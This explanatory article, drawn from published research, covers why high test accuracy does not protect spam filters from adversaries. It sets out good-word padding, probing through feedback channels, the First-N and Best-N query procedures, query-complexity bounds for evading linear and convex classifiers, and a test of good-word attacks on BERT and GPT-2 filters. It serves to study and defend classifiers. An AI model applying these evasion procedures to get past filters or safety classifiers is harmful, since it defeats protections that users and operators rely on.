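# Why accurate spam and abuse filters fail against attackers who probe them

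## What does a filter's test accuracy measure?

A filter is a program that decides whether to block an input, such as an email, a web page, a file, a social network post, or a request to an AI system. Most filters are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and developers usually build them with machine learning. People label a large collection of past messages as harmful or legitimate, and an algorithm learns which features go with each label. The developers then run the filter on labelled messages not used in training. Test accuracy is the share of these messages that the filter classifies correctly. For email spam, published figures have often been above 99%. Even when such a figure is correct, the filter can do badly against a sender who studies it, because the figure is an average over messages whose senders were not studying the filter.

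The spam filters of the early 2000s are a good place to start because they are simple enough to work through by hand, and their developers published both how they worked and the results.

### How a message becomes a score

Most of these filters used some form of naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. During training the algorithm counts how often each word occurs in spam and how often it occurs in legitimate mail. For a new message with the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the filter computes

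S = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

Here P(wᵢ | spam) is the frequency of the word in spam, and the logarithms are natural. A word adds about 2.3 to the score if it is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and subtracts about 2.3 if the reverse is true. The first term accounts for the share of all mail that is spam. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, write the rule as one sum for each class and choose the class with the larger sum; S is the difference between the two sums. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class, so "refinance" carries the same weight whatever words surround it. The filter blocks the message if S is above a chosen threshold. The decision boundary separates the messages that score above the threshold from those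 that do not.

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a variant that many other programmers built on. He trained it on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages from his own mail. The filter gives every word a spam probability p, picks the fifteen words in a new message whose p is farthest from a neutral 0.5, and combines their probabilities. It omits the term for the overall share of spam because that share changed too much from hour to hour in Graham's mail to be useful. In the notation above, each of the fifteen words contributes log [p / (1 − p)] to the score. Graham blocked messages with a combined probability above 0.9, which corresponds to a score above 2.20.

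One of his examples is a business proposition whose fifteen words pull in both directions:

| Word | Spam probability | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 each | +4.60 each |
| enter | 0.91 | +2.28 |
| quality | 0.89 | +2.11 |
| investment | 0.86 | +1.79 |
| valuable | 0.82 | +1.54 |
| very | 0.15 | −1.75 |
| organization | 0.12 | −1.95 |
| supported, people's | 0.09 each | −2.31 each |
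| sorry | 0.08 | −2.41 |
| standardization | 0.07 | −2.53 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.05 each | −3.00 each |
| **Total** | **0.9027** | **+2.23** |

The filter caught this spam by a margin of 0.03. With a neutral word in place of "valuable", the total would have been 0.69 and the message would have gone to the inbox.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a spam message that the filter lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a legitimate message that it blocks. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, so it doesn't distinguish between the two errors. Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, and precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam.

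These measures can change a lot even when what the filter has learned stays the same. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam ran several open-source filters on all the email one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, a total of 49,086 messages, of which 40,048 were spam. The filters got the messages one at a time in order of arrival, with the correct label after each. For one filter, Bogofilter, they reported results at its default threshold and at the threshold that would, in hindsight, have given the highest accuracy. The counts in the right-hand column are calculated from their percentages.

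| Bogofilter | Default threshold | Most accurate threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 7 (0.08%) | about 113 (1.25%) |
| Misses | 2,656 (6.63%) | about 236 (0.59%) |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 93.4% | 99.4% |
| Precision | 99.98% | 99.7% |

The right-hand column shows far higher accuracy, but the mailbox's owner would probably not consider it better, because it means losing about 113 legitimate messages instead of 7. Graham thought that for most users, losing a real message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Cormack and Lynam concluded that every filter in their study would have produced too many false alarms if its threshold had been set for accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of spam, so a program that blocked everything in this mailbox would have been 81.6% accurate.

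For these reasons, researchers often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold, but it is still an average over randomly drawn messages.

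### What a held-out test estimates

A held-out test is a test on labelled messages that the makers kept back from training. Suppose that these messages come at random from some source D, say all the mail that a certain person receives. The share that the filter gets wrong is then an estimate of

error = P(filter's answer ≠ true label), for a message drawn at random from D

and the estimate gets tighter as the sample grows. With 40,048 spams to go on, Cormack and Lynam could place Bogofilter's miss rate between 6.39% and 6.88% with 95% confidence. They also stated the condition on which such an interval rests, which is that the test mail is a sample from an endless population of "materially similar email". The interval allows for the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for a change in D.

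The famous figures of 2003 and 2004 were estimates of this sort, some of them rough. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported that 4 of the roughly 1,750 spams Graham received in a month got past his filter. It also reported 5 false alarms in about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate he did not trust because the sample was so small. In August of that year, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) put his filtering rate at over 99.7% and cited a figure of 99.9% from Brian Burton, who wrote the SpamProbe filter. Graham's 99.7% is recall, although people easily mistake it for accuracy, and it describes how a filter trained on one man's mail performed on that man's mail.

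William Yerazunis (2004) reported in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* that by January 2004 the software site SourceForge hosted more than twenty Bayesian filters, nearly all advertising accuracy of about 99.9%. He asked how to exceed that figure, but his own experiment gave lower accuracy. He shuffled a public collection of 4,147 messages ten times and tested on the last 500 of each shuffle. A plain Bayesian filter made 92 errors in the 5,000 trials, an accuracy of 98.2%, and his best variant made 56. Yerazunis considered the collection a torture test and rarely reached 90% when he classified its messages himself.

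Yerazunis put human accuracy at 99.84%, which would make the advertised filters better than a person. That comparison is weak because the human figure comes from Yerazunis sorting the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreeing with himself on three of them (Cormack, 2008, *Email Spam Filtering*). Hotmail users who sorted a random selection of their own mail had an error rate of 3%.

In Cormack and Lynam's independent test, the total error of the six learning filters ranged from 0.9% to 5.4%. SpamProbe missed 1.03% of the spam, ten times what Burton's figure implies, though it was tested on a different person's mail and with no prior training. The advertised numbers were therefore somewhat optimistic, but not absurd. The best filters in the study cut the spam reaching the recipient from about 150 messages a day to about 2.

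### When the source reacts

In the same months, Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories objected in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers were treating spam filtering as static text classification, where they train a filter on one part of a fixed set of labelled texts and test it on the rest. A filter on a live mail account ("in vivo") receives a stream of mail that keeps changing. In one user's mail, the share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% on different days of a single month. Fawcett called accuracy a misleading measure for such a task, and he distinguished two reasons why the content of spam changes.

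Spam changes partly because the products it advertises change. When playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted" went on sale in April 2003, sellers advertised them mainly by spam. These messages soon became less common, and the words specific to them lost most of their value as evidence of spam. Christmas offers are seasonal. This ordinary drift would happen even without filters.

Spammers also respond to filters. Once filters began to scan for "viagra" and "click here", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" and put invisible HTML comments inside words. Fawcett wrote that data miners were not used to this. They analyse data and use the results without expecting the source of the data to react.

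Ordinary drift, the change in mail over time, is fairly mild. Filter builders have always known that their training mail is not a random sample of future mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, call the assumption that it is "clearly not true", since the future mail does not exist yet. They measured how much worse a filter performs when its training data is old. On one person's mail, the chance that the filter would rank a random spam below a random legitimate message rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% as the training messages aged by up to ten months, a change small enough to be noise. The loss was larger on a second person's mail. Retraining on recent messages makes up for much of this loss.

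If spammers change their messages according to what a filter blocks, the source is no longer a fixed D but a D(f) that depends on the filter f in use. A sample collected beforehand, however large, cannot stand in for D(f), because it does not contain the messages that f will provoke. According to Cormack's review, a common assumption of filter tests is that the filter has no effect on the sender.

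There is evidence that spammers' attempts to adapt hurt filters less in practice than one might fear. Their early tricks often backfired. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, while the disguised "V1agra" had 0.9998 because legitimate senders don't spell it that way. Cormack and Lynam looked for signs of adaptation over the eight months they studied and found them only in a filter with fixed, hand-written rules, whose miss rate rose from 7.7% to 11.4%. The learning filters, which were corrected after every mistake, held steady or improved.

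That is a point in favour of filters that keep learning, but the experiment replayed archived mail. A spam message sent in November 2003 is the same whether or not Bogofilter blocks it in the laboratory, and its sender never finds out. The archive therefore includes spammers' existing tactics against filters in general, but no responses to the particular filter under test. Cormack and Lynam wrote that how far spam can adapt to better filters had yet to be studied.

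### Average error and findable error

Graham saw early on that a spam filter's errors come partly from "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter", and not from chance alone. This changes what an error rate means. His filter missed four spams in a month, or 0.23% of the total. Two happened to use words common in his legitimate mail, one scored 0.88, just under the threshold, and the last was a few neutral sentences and a link. That rate is a fair guess for the next month too, as long as spammers don't know which messages got through. A spammer who did know could use any of the four as a template.

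Suppose two filters each miss 4 spams out of 1,750. The first filter's misses are unrelated, and a small change to any of the four messages would get it caught. The second filter misses all four because a certain phrase outweighs everything else in the message. A held-out test gives both filters the same score because it counts errors regardless of whether they share a cause. The score also barely reflects weaknesses that ordinary mail seldom exposes. If almost nobody happens to use the phrase, the flaw hardly affects the score, even if adding the phrase would let many different spams through.

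Test accuracy measures how often a filter errs on average, not whether someone looking for its errors can find them and use them again. Even if a filter missed only 0.23% of spam in testing, a spammer who discovers a phrase that gets past it and puts that phrase in every message will get close to 100% of them through.

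## How does an attacker find the messages a filter misses?

Graham wrote in 2003 that a spammer can get past a Bayesian filter only by adding words that count as legitimate or using fewer that count as spam. Dropping spam words is awkward because an advertisement for cheap mortgages has to mention mortgages somehow, but adding words leaves the sales pitch unchanged. In what researchers call a good-word attack, the spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail to lower its score. A single word can be enough. Graham's filter caught the business proposition with a score of 2.23, but one more word as innocent as "supported" would have lowered the score to −1.62, partly by pushing "valuable" out of the fifteen words that count.

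The spammer can't see the weights, though, and in December 2002 Graham saw no way for spammers to work out the most innocent words in a person's mail. These are the names of friends and the terms of a trade, which differ for each recipient. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, checked Graham's view against the experiments published since, including one of his own. He distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses which words are good, from active ones, in which the spammer also learns which messages arrived. Active attacks are a form of probing, and each query consists of a test message and the result of whether it arrived.

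### Feedback channels

Probing needs a feedback channel, which is any means by which the sender learns whether the filter blocked a message. Email has several.

The method that got the most attention in 2004 was the remote image. An email written in HTML can tell the recipient's mail program to fetch a picture from a web server. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a mailing list for Python programmers, explained that the spammer puts the recipient's email address into the picture's web address, so that a request for the picture shows who opened the message. Such an image, often too small to see, is called a web bug. But Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), pointed out that a request proves only that something opened the message, not that a person read it or that the filter had left it unmarked. If no request comes, the filter may have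 blocked the message, or the recipient may not have looked at it.

Mail servers also send responses directly to the sender. Graham-Cumming lists bounce messages (non-delivery reports) and the error codes a server can return while it is still receiving the mail. According to Virus Bulletin's *Cutwail botnet sent 1.7 trillion spam messages* (2011), researchers who got into the control servers of Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers, found logs that recorded how much of its spam had been delivered.

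Finally, spammers can send test messages to their own accounts. Wittel and Wu noted that someone with an account inside an organisation can test and refine attacks on its filter. A spammer can do the same with a public mail service by opening an account, sending it a message and checking which folder the message lands in. This gives the clearest signal of the three methods, but it helps only if the spammer's account has the same filter as everyone else's.

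### Guessing without feedback

Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free program that sorts a person's mail with a naive Bayes filter trained on that person's messages. He presented two attacks on it at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

Wittel and Wu tried something similar on two other filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They added between 10 and 400 words to a two-line advertisement for a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions for each number of words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", labeled 978 of the 1,000 versions unsure and none legitimate when the added words were 100 random dictionary words. With 100 common English words instead, it labeled 943 versions legitimate.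 It still labeled 735 legitimate after Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to its training data.

This contradicts Graham-Cumming's result, at least for long lists of dictionary words, and Wittel and Wu suggested that different training mail or scoring might explain the difference. Their test also somewhat favored the attacker. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that their messages had hardly any header lines, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

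A spammer who targets a particular person can better guess which words that person's filter treats as legitimate. Graham-Cumming (2004) wrote in the Python thread *spam classification breaker* that he had collected the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public web pages. His filter classified about 40% of them as purely legitimate. Peters described an easier method that he had rarely seen, in which the spammer replies to the victim's post on a public mailing list and quotes the whole post. The victim's own words then get the advertisement past the filter. Peters doubted that this sold much, since a person who opens an apparent reply and finds an advertisement is more likely to be annoyed than to buy.

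### Ten thousand messages to one person

In his active attack, Graham-Cumming again added random words to a short spam, but this time he also put a web bug in each message. When the bug reported that a message had arrived, he used that message's added words to train a second Bayesian filter, which learned which words helped spam get past the first. Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* summarised the slides as a contest between a good POPFile and an evil one, which the evil one won. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam through.

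"Berkshire" and "Marriott" were among them. A reader of the Python list found this strange, and Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had once been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. These are the sort of personal words that Graham had thought no spammer could discover, but an attacker could find them without knowing why they worked.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, objected that spammers have lists of millions of people, and that sending and tracking trillions of messages to attack each personal filter separately is highly impractical. "Trillions" may be too high. At 10,000 messages per person, a list of ten million people would take 100 billion messages. Cutwail, which according to Virus Bulletin sent well over three billion messages a day in 2009 and 2010, could have sent that many in about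 a month. But the objection still holds, because the spammer would have spent that month on tests before making a sale and would have ended up with ten million different word lists. Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical.

He also thought the attack was easy to stop. If mail programs don't load remote images, the web bug sends nothing back, and he wrote in 2006 that cutting off all feedback to spammers, including bounce messages and server errors, "trivially" defeats any active attack. Atwood noted that Microsoft's Outlook Express had already begun to block images from senders who weren't in the user's address book, with the second service pack for Windows XP.

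Both arguments are much weaker when many people share a filter. Wittel and Wu observed that Graham-Cumming's method might be worth the effort against a large group of users who share one filter configuration, because one word list then works on all of them. Cutting off feedback is also harder. A mail provider can suppress bounces and images, but it has to put each message in the inbox or the spam folder, and a spammer with an account there can check where a test message went.

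### Good words for Hotmail

Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research studied this case in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They used mail that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained on 500,000 messages from before 1 May 2004 and tested on 10,000 that other users received from 1 to 8 May. Each volunteer had labelled only a few messages, so they trained one filter for everybody.

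Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression. Both add up word weights, but naive Bayes sets each weight from that word's frequencies alone, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together so that the sums predict the labels as well as possible. They set both thresholds to give 10% false alarms. That rate is high, but some of the false alarms came from volunteers mislabelling their mail, and the filters were easier to attack in a brief trial at 5%. At equal false alarm rates, the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer misses than naive Bayes.

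To compare attacks, they rescaled the weights so that the median score of blocked spam was exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 is then enough to get half of the blocked spam through, and an attack is better if it needs fewer words.

They started with guessing. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. The most frequent words of ordinary English helped a little, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Anyone could compute such a list, since archives of spam were public. The number of words needed depended on which collection of ordinary English the attacker used:

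| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussion groups | 257 | 149 |

The source that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. A spammer without feedback cannot know which list to use, so the figures of 112 and 149 make guessing look somewhat more effective than it is. The maximum entropy filter was harder to fool with three of the four sources.

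### Two messages one word apart

Lowd and Meek saw a weakness in Graham-Cumming's way of probing. The attacker learns very little until a message happens to contain a group of words strong enough to get it past the filter. If 0.04% of messages with random words get through, 10,000 queries produce about four successes.

Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 1.0, a spam message scores 2.5, and the word "thursday" has a weight of −1.0. Adding "thursday" lowers the score to 1.5, and the filter still blocks the message. A word with no weight would get the same result, so the attacker can't tell that "thursday" lowers the score. If the attacker instead adds "thursday" to a message that scores 1.1, the score falls to 0.1, the message gets through, and the attacker learns that "thursday" is a good word. Any word with a weight of −0.1 or below would have gotten this second message through.

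So the attacker wants a message that the filter only just blocks. Lowd and Meek find one by turning a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time. They take out the words that don't belong in the spam, then put in the spam's words, and stop as soon as the filter blocks the result. Suppose that the legitimate message consists of "thursday" (−1.0) and "agenda" (−0.4), and the spam of "free" (+0.6), "click" (+0.5) and "refinance" (+1.4):

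| Message | Score | Filter's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| thursday, agenda | −1.4 | passes |
| agenda | −0.4 | passes |
| (no words) | 0 | passes |
| free | 0.6 | passes |
| free, click | 1.1 | blocks |

The attacker sees only the last column, but that is enough to tell that the threshold lies between the scores of the last two messages, because they differ by one word and get opposite answers. How close those scores are to the threshold depends on which word changed the answer. If "refinance" had come before "click", the search would have ended on a message scoring 2.0, and only words as strong as "thursday" would have changed the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek found this to be rare in practice, and an attacker who runs into it can start again from two other messages.

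### First-N and Best-N

In First-N, the simpler of the two procedures, the attacker adds one dictionary word at a time to the barely blocked message. The attacker records each word that gets the message through the filter and stops after finding N of them. Testing each word takes one query.

The words on this list are all good, but some are far better than others, and the filter doesn't reveal their weights. The second procedure, Best-N, ranks the words by testing them against spam words. To find spam words, the attacker adds dictionary words to the barely passing message and notes which ones get it blocked. Suppose "winner" is one, with a weight of +0.5. Adding it to the barely blocked message in the example above raises the score from 1.1 to 1.6. Adding "thursday" as well lowers the score to 0.6, and the message passes. Adding "regards" instead, with a weight of −0.2, lowers the score only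 to 1.4, and the filter blocks the message. The attacker now knows that "thursday" outweighs "winner" and "regards" does not.

In this way, each spam word splits the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group is too big for the list, the attacker drops the weaker words and splits the stronger group again with another spam word. If the stronger group fits, the attacker adds all of it to the list and searches the weaker words for enough to fill the remaining places. The search ends when the list is full or ten spam words in a row have brought no progress.

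Lowd and Meek ran each procedure 100 times against each filter with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through and how many queries it took to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Queries | Maximum entropy: words | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess, no feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
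| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Best-N is expensive mainly because it tests the whole dictionary twice, once for good words and once for spam words, which already takes about 46,000 queries. Lowd and Meek thought that an attacker could save many of these by testing only the words that guessing had marked as promising. Whether the price is worth paying depends on what stands behind the filter. In their view 100,000 test messages are a reasonable cost for getting 10 million spams delivered, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. (How low the number of queries can go in general is the subject of the next section.)

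### The better filter lost more

Maximum entropy was by far the worse of these two filters once the attacker could probe. Someone choosing between them on the test results would have picked it because it had 31% fewer misses, and it was also harder to fool by guessing from three of the four word sources.

Lowd and Meek measured this on whole messages. They added words to each blocked spam message, one at a time, until the filter let it through. The words were drawn at random from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. With First-N words, 62.5% of the spam that naive Bayes had been blocking got past it, as did 99.8% of the spam that the maximum entropy filter had been blocking. With Best-N words, the figures were 87.2% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy.

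They gave no raw miss rates, because errors in the volunteers' labels made them meaningless. Suppose for illustration that naive Bayes misses 100 of every 1,000 spams, so that the maximum entropy filter misses 69. Their percentages then work out as follows:

| Blocked, out of 1,000 spams | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 900 | 931 |
| First-N words added | 337 | 2 |
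| Best-N words added | 115 | fewer than 1 |

An advantage of 31 messages in the static test goes with a disadvantage of 335 against the cheaper attack.

This happens because the two filters spread their weights differently. On average, a good word weighed about the same in both, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy. But the strongest good word weighed −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. Adding maximum entropy's strongest word to the median blocked spam would move it nearly two-thirds of the way to the threshold. Such weights do little harm on ordinary mail, where spammers don't know about them, and they presumably help the filter recognise legitimate messages. An attacker who guesses will mostly miss these words, but one who probes the filter can find them.

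Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by retraining the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to help further but reduce accuracy when nobody was attacking. Some of this type of filter's accuracy in the static test therefore seems to come from the same large weights that make it easy to evade.

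The experiment shows that a static test can rank two filters in the wrong order for someone who expects attackers to probe their filter. It covered only two filters, one mail service and one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that more accurate filters are generally weaker.

Both filters also ignore word order. Language models read words in context, but good words can still fool some of them. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, as spam filters on a public collection that includes mail from the energy company Enron. Both missed about 1% of the spam. Tang and Li then analysed a simpler filter trained on the same collection to find eleven good words, including "kaminski" and "enrononline", and added them to the spam. When the words came after the first sentence, GPT-2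 missed 33% of the spam and BERT missed 35%. When they came at the end of the message, GPT-2 missed only 5% and BERT 3%.

Good words at the very beginning raised the figures to 100%, but the two models read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a message, so the good words may simply have pushed the advertisement past that limit. The limit probably inflates the figures for the second position as well, and it would explain why words at the end had so little effect. Good words do seem to work on such filters, but this experiment can't show how well.

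Probing a neural network can also take more queries than an attacker would like. One published method replaces each word of a message in turn and gets a new score from the filter each time. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, call this impractical for real attackers, who have limited access and make few queries to avoid detection. The method also requires the filter's score, which spammers rarely see, while an attacker using First-N or Best-N only has to know whether the message arrived.

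### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek considered a few defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can hide the words in plausible text, for instance in paragraphs copied from the web. It could give random wrong answers to confuse the probing, but then the spammer repeats each test and averages the results. The only remedy they found effective was to retrain the filter often, so that good words stop being good once spammers overuse them. (Later work found another for this particular attack: *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes filters built so that good-word attacks can't work at all.)

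They tested retraining in a small experiment. They split the 10,000 test messages in half and padded the spam in the first half with good words, as an attacker would. Then they added multiple copies of this half to the original 500,000 training messages, to give it more weight, and retrained the filters. On the second half, where the spam was padded from the same word lists, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, ranging from 0.15% less to 1.38% more. Maximum entropy, which had lost nearly all its ability to block spam, did about as well as naive Bayes after retraining.

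This result is strong, but it covers a narrow case in which the defender had a few thousand labelled examples of the attack before the test began. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that worked best on padded and unpadded test messages, which may make the recovery look slightly better than it would be in use. They called the study preliminary and left other attack frequencies and supplies of labelled mail to future work.

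The bigger limitation is that the attacker in this experiment did not adapt. After the retraining, the spam still contained words from the old lists, and nobody ran First-N or Best-N against the new filter. The recovery shows that a filter can unlearn a given set of good words, but not how long an attacker would need to find new ones. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster. First-N had needed 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, but a spammer can send them without waiting for each answer.

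## How many attempts does it take?

The simplest attacker learns nothing from failure and keeps sending new variants of a message until one arrives. If each variant gets past the filter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n variants gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter misses one variant in a thousand, an attacker who tries variants at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one through after 1,000 tries and a 95% chance after about 3,000. Graham-Cumming's random words got a message through 0.04% of the time, so a spammer with that success rate would need about 7,500 messages for a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries, where p is the fraction of variants the filter misses. If the filter misses a tenth as many, this attacker needs ten times as many tries.

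Variants of the same advertisement are not independent, because they share a sales pitch, a link and often a sender. Suppose that for half of all advertisements, each variant passes with probability 0.002, while for the other half no variant ever passes. The average pass rate is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries drops from 63% to 43%, and no number of tries can raise it above 50%.

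The same similarity helps the attacker after the first success, because a variant that has passed once will probably pass again. If every copy had an independent 0.001 chance of passing, delivering 10 million copies would take about 10 billion messages. A spammer who finds a reusable variant after 1,000 tries needs 10,001,000 messages.

### Halving the distance

An attacker can get by with far fewer queries by using the filter's answers to choose each one. The search for a barely blocked message in the previous section turned a legitimate message into spam one word at a time. If the two messages differ in 200 words, that can take 200 queries. The attacker can instead make half of the changes at once. If the filter passes the result, one of the remaining changes must get the message blocked. If the filter blocks it, one of the changes already made did so. Each query halves the number of changes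 left to search, so eight queries are enough.

Binary search finds the decision boundary on a line of length G to within a distance η in log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up. That is 10 queries for a precision of one part in a thousand and 20 for one part in a million.

A spammer who has found the boundary still needs a passing message that is close to the one they wanted to send. The message that barely passes may be half newsletter and half advertisement, and few people would buy anything because of it.

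### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their study of good words, turned this into a mathematical problem. They describe a message by its features x₁, x₂ and so on, and the attacker's ideal message by xᵃ. The cost of sending a different message x is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would cost more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes.

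Lowd and Meek call a filter "ACRE k-learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if an attacker can always find a passing message whose cost is at most k times the minimum for any passing message, using a polynomial number of queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, can query any combination of them, and starts with one blocked message and one passing message.

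Not every filter is learnable in this sense. If a filter passes exactly two messages and the attacker knows only the one that suits them less, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Attackers can learn much more by probing linear filters, which add up weights as naive Bayes and maximum entropy do.

When the features can take any value, an attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε above zero. Starting from a message next to the boundary, the attacker changes one feature at a time until the filter's classification changes. The smaller the necessary change, the larger the feature's weight. The attacker then returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because lowering the score by the same amount with any other feature would cost more.

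Words are harder to work with because these filters only register whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can change the answer is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the other words can bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and checking that may require trying a huge number of combinations.

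The attacker doesn't need to know this about every word. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, a simple procedure finds a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a passing message and lists its differences from the ideal spam. They then undo any unnecessary change, replace two changes with one new one wherever the result still passes, and stop when neither step works. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than some two of the attacker's changes combined, so the procedure would not have stopped.

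Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version on filters trained on their 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list:

| Filter | Words the attacker could try | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
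| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most frequent | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The typical result was within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. Trying only frequent words cut the number of queries by about 90%, and against the maximum entropy filter the attacker needed only two more words. These figures exclude runs that could not start because no swap of words in the message body changed the filter's classification, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The procedure also uses far more queries than First-N, which offers no guarantee about cost.

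### Beyond linear filters

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to a larger family, convex-inducing filters, for which the blocked inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both sets are convex for a linear filter, but only the passed set is convex for a detector that passes whatever lies within a certain distance of normal network traffic.

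When the blocked set is convex and the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of changes, as above, the attacker can approximate the minimum cost by binary search. The inputs within a given cost of the ideal message form a diamond with two corners for each feature, and each corner changes only that feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them because the blocked set is convex, so the minimum cost must be higher. If any corner passes, the attacker has a working input at that cost.

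With D features and L halving steps, this method takes at most 2DL queries. If the attacker's first upper and lower estimates of the minimum cost differ by a factor of 1,000, and a result within 10% is good enough, L is 7. For 1,000 features, the maximum is then 14,000 queries. An improved version needs on the order of L + √L·D queries. Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L.

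The other cases are much worse for the attacker. If only the passing set is convex, the method needs on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, which is polynomial but comes to about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker wants to minimize straight-line distance, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing a distance within twice the minimum would take more than 10⁶² queries, because a ball bulges out between the tested points and enclosing it takes an enormous number of them.

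Such a lower bound gives a defender little assurance, because it applies to the hardest filter of its kind to evade and to an attacker who insists on changing the message almost as little as possible. Most spammers would settle for a message that works. The upper bounds are also idealised, since they assume a filter that stays fixed during the attack and an attacker who can query any point in feature space. Nelson and colleagues note that real queries have to be actual emails, that it is generally difficult to construct an email with a chosen set of features, and that the answers may be noisy.

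### Preparing the attack on a substitute

An attacker can also do most of the searching offline. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the filter, finds a change that fools the substitute, and sends only the finished result to the real filter. The attack works if it transfers, meaning the change also fools the real filter.

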